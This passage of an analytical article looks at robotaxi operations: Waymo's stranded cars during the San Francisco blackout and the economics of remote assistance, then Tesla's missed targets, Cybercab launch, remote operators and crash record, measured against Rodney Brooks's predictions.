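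*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stranded Waymos blocked city transit vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes.

The effect on emergency crews was worse than the company's phrase suggests:

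- At the substation itself, firefighters had to move a Waymo to let other units in.
- A stationary Waymo stopped an ambulance on its way to a call near Natoma and 7th Streets and delayed it by 40 minutes.
- During a fire near Grant Avenue, another Waymo blocked a unit on its way there. A dispatcher who had called the company to get the car moved was still on hold at 5:53 pm, about ten minutes later.

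The city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor contacted the company that evening. The city had needed the mayor to intervene once before, in June 2025, to get a response from Waymo.

The SFMTA warned that its records undercount the incidents, because staff were busy with the emergency, and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

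Waymo added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals and a way for staff to mark an area as blacked out. Marking an area gives the cars more context and reduces requests. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was small. Brooks compared them to a debugging feature that engineers would normally have made unnecessary before a large launch.

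If the cars can safely cross dark signals with fewer checks, as Waymo believes, they did not need much of the help they requested. That would support the company's claim that its software does the driving. But the cars still waited for the answers. McNamara said the software resolves most requests by itself, but that did not help in the ambulance's case.

The blackout also exposed a weakness in having a few agents serve a large fleet. A few are normally enough because cars need help at different times. At 30 seconds a request, the 70 agents on duty worldwide can answer 140 requests a minute. If all 829 cars had requested help at once, the last would have waited about six minutes, even with every agent working on San Francisco, and might have needed help again at another dark signal a few blocks later.

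Brooks asked what would happen in a large earthquake, which could take down the mobile network and leave support workers busy looking after themselves. McNamara wrote that a car that loses contact can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. Nobody has seen a whole fleet do that in a disaster. The SFMTA wants the state to require the companies to provide emergency plans and rehearse with the city. Waymo's fix specifically addresses power cuts, and little more than six months later its cars jammed the north of the city on 4 July.

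### What the help costs

Brooks predicted in 2025 that the rate of human intervention would decide whether robotaxis make money, but remote advice seems to cost too little to decide that. In January 2026 he put Waymo's revenue at about $350 million a year, which is roughly $17 a ride at 400,000 rides a week. If an agent costs $50 an hour, remote assistance adds about $1.50 to the cost of each ride. That hourly figure is a deliberately high guess, given that half of the agents work in the Philippines.

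Work on the street and in the depots could cost more than the remote agents do. Paying someone $20 through Honk to shut a door uses up the revenue from an average ride, though if only one ride in a hundred needs this, the cost averages 20 cents a ride. McNamara described the remote agents as a relatively small part of the staff who support the fleet. The others include mechanics, electricians, security guards and people who prepare the cars for passengers. He wrote that Waymo brings hundreds of such jobs to the cities it serves, but he didn't say how much they cost.

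Monthly figures compiled by Platform Aeronaut show that the share of Waymo's California miles driven without a paying passenger fell from 50% in the first quarter of 2025 to 41.1% in the second quarter of 2026, then rose back to 47.9% in the third quarter. With that rise, Waymo went from driving 1.7 miles for each passenger mile to driving 1.9, which means about 13% more charging, wear and cleaning for the same paid distance.

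Cars also need remote help when they are empty. Hubbard found that the rate of remote assistance stops was 4.9 per 1,000 miles in both quarters. The cars drove more miles per ride, so stops rose from about 3.3 to 4 per 100 rides. These figures don't yet show the steady improvement that McNamara described, though two quarters are too few to establish a trend.

Much of the empty driving could disappear if demand catches up with the fleet. In the second quarter, Waymo's cars drove 26% of their miles with no ride assigned and only 15% on the way to a passenger. The unassigned miles then grew by half in three months. On these figures, Waymo's profitability depends more on how many paid rides each car gives in a day and how many people it takes to keep that car on the road than on how often remote staff advise it.

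## Was Brooks right about Tesla?

Brooks was right that Tesla kept missing its own deadlines. But in January 2026 he badly underestimated how soon Tesla would run taxis with nobody in the front seats. It is too early to judge his claim that only Waymo and Zoox will matter by 2036.

### The promises to owners

Tesla sells its customers driving software called Full Self-Driving (FSD). For a decade, Tesla usually said the software would work without supervision by the end of the following year, according to Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*. On 21 October 2026, Tesla changed its answer to the middle of 2027. FSD in owners' cars is still a Level 2 system, so the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but a person has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment.

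Tesla also told owners that their cars would earn money as robotaxis when not in use. Brooks partly believed this. His 2018 prediction about ten cities assumed that the taxis would be cars people drove themselves at other times, and in January 2025 he admitted of Musk, "I got suckered by his hype". He wrote that the prospect of robotaxi income had persuaded many buyers to pay for the software in advance. The Cybercab, a two-seat taxi without a steering wheel or pedals that Tesla unveiled in 2024, changed his mind. If Tesla needed a special car for its taxi service, its customers' cars would presumably not become robotaxis soon.

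ABC News' *Musk launches steering-wheel-free taxi service* (2026) reports that Musk still hopes to turn hundreds of thousands of Teslas into part-time taxis with a software update. Tesla also plans to sell the first Cybercabs to customers by the end of 2026, although Dow points out that a private buyer would get a car with no steering wheel and no software to drive it. Brooks's criticism of the part-time taxi promise stands, because owners still can't use their cars as driverless taxis.

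Tesla's actual taxi service looks much more like Waymo's. In 2023 Musk agreed with a supporter who called Waymo's and Cruise's technology brittle and unable to scale. A year later, Understanding AI's *On self driving, Waymo is playing chess while Tesla plays checkers* predicted that Tesla would also need remote operators and crews to rescue stuck cars, and would have to expand one city at a time. Its author had just tried FSD for 45 minutes and had to correct it twice, but noticed no mistakes in over two hours of driverless Waymo rides. The article was right about remote operators and gradual expansion. Brooks's general complaint that companies deliver something other than what they promised applies more strongly to Tesla than to Waymo, because Tesla's customers had paid for what it promised.

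### The Austin launch and the targets for 2025

Tesla opened its taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen Model Y cars and an employee in the front seat of each, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). Brooks objected that the employee sometimes had to move into the driver's seat, which made the robotaxi an ordinary Tesla with a person driving.

According to Brooks, Musk said in October that Tesla's Austin fleet would reach 500 cars by the end of the year. By November, Musk was saying only that the fleet would double, which Brooks took to mean 60 cars. Musk also wanted the service to be in Phoenix, San Francisco, Miami, Las Vegas, Dallas and Houston by the end of 2025.

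Tesla missed these targets by a wide margin. It had only 420 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas on 2 September 2026, eight months after the deadline, according to Xinhua's *Tesla launches driverless Cybercab service in U.S. Austin* (2026). *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that, of the six other cities, Dallas, Houston and Miami had driverless Teslas by then. In the San Francisco Bay Area, California's rules still required a safety monitor in every Tesla robotaxi. James did not list Phoenix or Las Vegas.

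Brooks had good reason to distrust Tesla's next set of promises, but on 1 January 2026 he went further and wrote that Tesla was "not on a path to becoming a real service". He thought the Cybercab was "years away from any realistic deployment" and might never arrive because humanoid robots would distract Musk.

### What happened next

Tesla started removing its monitors three weeks later, on 22 January, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter sharply critical of the company. For the first six months, Brooks's verdict still looked reasonable. Tesla counted about 380,000 miles without a monitor by 22 July, or roughly 15,000 a week. Bonk (2026) did not report until 20 August, in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, that the Austin fleet seemed to be running on its own. The total passed one million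 miles by 3 September and nearly reached two million by the end of that month.

In his summer 2026 post, Brooks mocked Tesla's "gold painted driverless taxis", which he said all had human drivers in them or "right behind in a chase car". Gold is the colour of the Cybercab, which Tesla was then testing on Austin's roads, as Curry (2026) reported on 1 July in *Elon Musk's Driverless Cybercab Finally Hits Public Roads*. His remark may well have been accurate about those test cars, but it would be wrong about Tesla's taxis in general, because some of the Model Ys had been carrying passengers without a monitor for months.

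Tesla's Cybercab carried its first paying passengers in Austin on the night of 3 September 2026, according to *Tesla Cybercab Is Now Taking Paying Customers In Austin* (Smith, 2026). Tesla had authorization to run 45 of them there. Riders can't request one, because the app sends either a Cybercab or a Model Y depending on group size and which cars are free. Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI work, described the service as "open to the entire public", as quoted in Slashdot's *Tesla Launches Steering-Wheel-Free Cybercab Robotaxi In Austin* (2026).

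It is less certain that no employees were involved on the road. A monitor inside a Cybercab could do little except press the stop button, which makes the car pull over when it is safe and connects the passenger to support staff. An employee following in a chase car is harder to rule out, because ABC News defines Tesla's "unsupervised" cars as those without safety drivers aboard, and a car being followed would fit that definition. It is unclear whether anyone followed the first paying passengers.

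The federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), said on launch day that it was in contact with Tesla and evaluating the situation. American carmakers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards, so the regulator can review a certification after a car is on the road. By December, its evaluation had not stopped the service from growing.

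Tesla had more than 300 Cybercabs in Austin by October. Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that they were also running in Dallas by 2 December and were due to start in Miami on 10 December. Kothari puts the whole robotaxi fleet at more than 1,300 vehicles, using figures from Robotaxi Tracker, a site that combines public data with user reports. That total may include cars with safety monitors.

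The service still had obvious gaps. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour* that a passenger's trip in September took an hour longer than it should have because the car couldn't use highways. If the Cybercab had stayed at 45 cars with that limitation, Brooks could have argued that this wasn't a "realistic deployment". That defence is much weaker with hundreds of cars in two cities, eight months after he said such a deployment was "years away".

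### How Tesla's mileage compares with Waymo's

In the week ending 18 October, Tesla's cars drove 438,000 miles in Austin without a monitor. Waymo had averaged 406,000 a week there between April and June. Musk declared that the race "was never a real contest", but Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, pointed out that Musk was comparing Tesla's best week with Waymo's spring average. Waymo publishes its mileage about three months after each quarter ends, so nobody outside the company could compare the two companies for the same week.

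Nationally, Tesla drove 558,000 miles in its best week up to mid-October, about as many as Waymo drove in an average day in the spring, when it was covering 3.9 million miles a week. The comparison favours Tesla, because it sets Tesla's best week against Waymo's average and uses a later date for Tesla, which was growing faster.

The Austin figure still counts against Brooks. Tesla drives as far there without monitors as Waymo did a few months earlier, so it has a real service in a large city, even if its service elsewhere is far smaller.

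On 2 December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed "10 million autonomous miles". Kothari noted that Tesla hadn't made clear whether this included miles with a monitor aboard, or testing before paid rides began. It probably includes at least some of these. Tesla had just under two million driverless miles at the end of September, so it would have needed to average about 900,000 a week to reach 10 million on driverless miles alone. That is possible if growth stayed very rapid, but it is 60% above the record week in October. The figure can't safely be compared with Waymo's total of rider-only miles, which excludes every mile with an employee in the car.

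### Remote drivers

Tesla fails Brooks's strict test of "driverless" more clearly than Waymo does, because its remote staff sometimes do the driving themselves.

Karen Steakley (2026), a policy director at Tesla, explained the arrangement to Senator Markey in March. Operators in Austin and Palo Alto answer requests from cars or passengers. They can advise the car, change its path, or nudge it a short distance forwards or backwards. In rare cases they can take direct control, but only once the car has slowed to 2 miles an hour or less. Steakley wrote that this avoids waiting for someone to come and move the car. She gave no figure for how often cars need any kind of help.

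The limit of 10 miles an hour on remote driving makes it implausible that Tesla is secretly driving its taxis remotely. But Motorhead found five crash reports to NHTSA in which a remote operator was driving, three of them since Tesla began removing monitors. In four of the five, the car had stopped or couldn't continue before the operator took over. Two of the reports mentioned the remote operator only in the written description, not in the field for who was driving. Motorhead found no such case in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox.

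Tesla's driverless cars meet the looser standard that Brooks adopted in the summer, but counting them doesn't affect his prediction about 50 cities, because Waymo was already in all six cities where Tesla was running cars without monitors in September.

### The crash record

Motorhead counted 43 robotaxi crashes in Tesla's federal reports between July 2025 and September 2026. A monitor was aboard in 19, and the other 24 involved driverless cars. In at least one driverless crash, someone was hurt and went to hospital.

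Tesla describes its record very differently. In July it claimed "zero notable incidents" in its first 380,000 unsupervised miles, according to Compton's *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (2026). The driverless cars had already had three crashes in May and three in June, so the claim depends on what Tesla considers notable. DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a machine-written Chinese news brief, says that in its first robotaxi safety report Tesla claimed no injuries up to 18 October. If the brief is accurate, that claim contradicts the hospital case in Motorhead's count, unless Tesla was using a narrower definition of injury.

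Motorhead argues that the robotaxis are getting less safe, because driverless crashes rose from three a month in early summer to nine in August and six in September. But the cars were also driving much further. If they had covered about 450,000 miles by the end of July, their crash rate fell by about half, from roughly one every 50,000 miles up to then to one every 100,000 in August and September. Twenty-four crashes of varying severity are too few to establish either trend, and two million miles is far too little to show how often the cars would kill someone.

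### Does Tesla matter?

Brooks's claim that "no one else matters" besides Waymo and Zoox is a forecast for the decade to 2036, so one good autumn for Tesla can't refute it, but it does make the claim harder to defend. Ranking Zoox ahead of Tesla already looks like a mistake, because Brooks wrote in the summer that Zoox was "still not really available to the public", and by September Tesla was selling rides without a monitor in six cities.

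His argument that a failure at Waymo or Zoox would scare off everyone else's investors also doesn't fit Tesla well. A collapse at Waymo would frighten Tesla's investors, but it wouldn't necessarily stop Tesla, which builds its own cars and already has a fleet on the road. Musk's trillion-dollar pay package also includes a target of a million robotaxis.

There are still good reasons to doubt that Tesla will catch up. Its cars rely on cameras alone, while Waymo and Zoox also use radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Most of its robotaxis are in Texas and Florida, where the rules are looser. It still can't offer paid driverless rides in California, which has two of Waymo's biggest markets. Brooks was right in January that Tesla had not cleared regulatory hurdles that Waymo and Zoox had cleared. If Tesla clears them in California, he will lose one of his strongest reasons for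 leaving it out.
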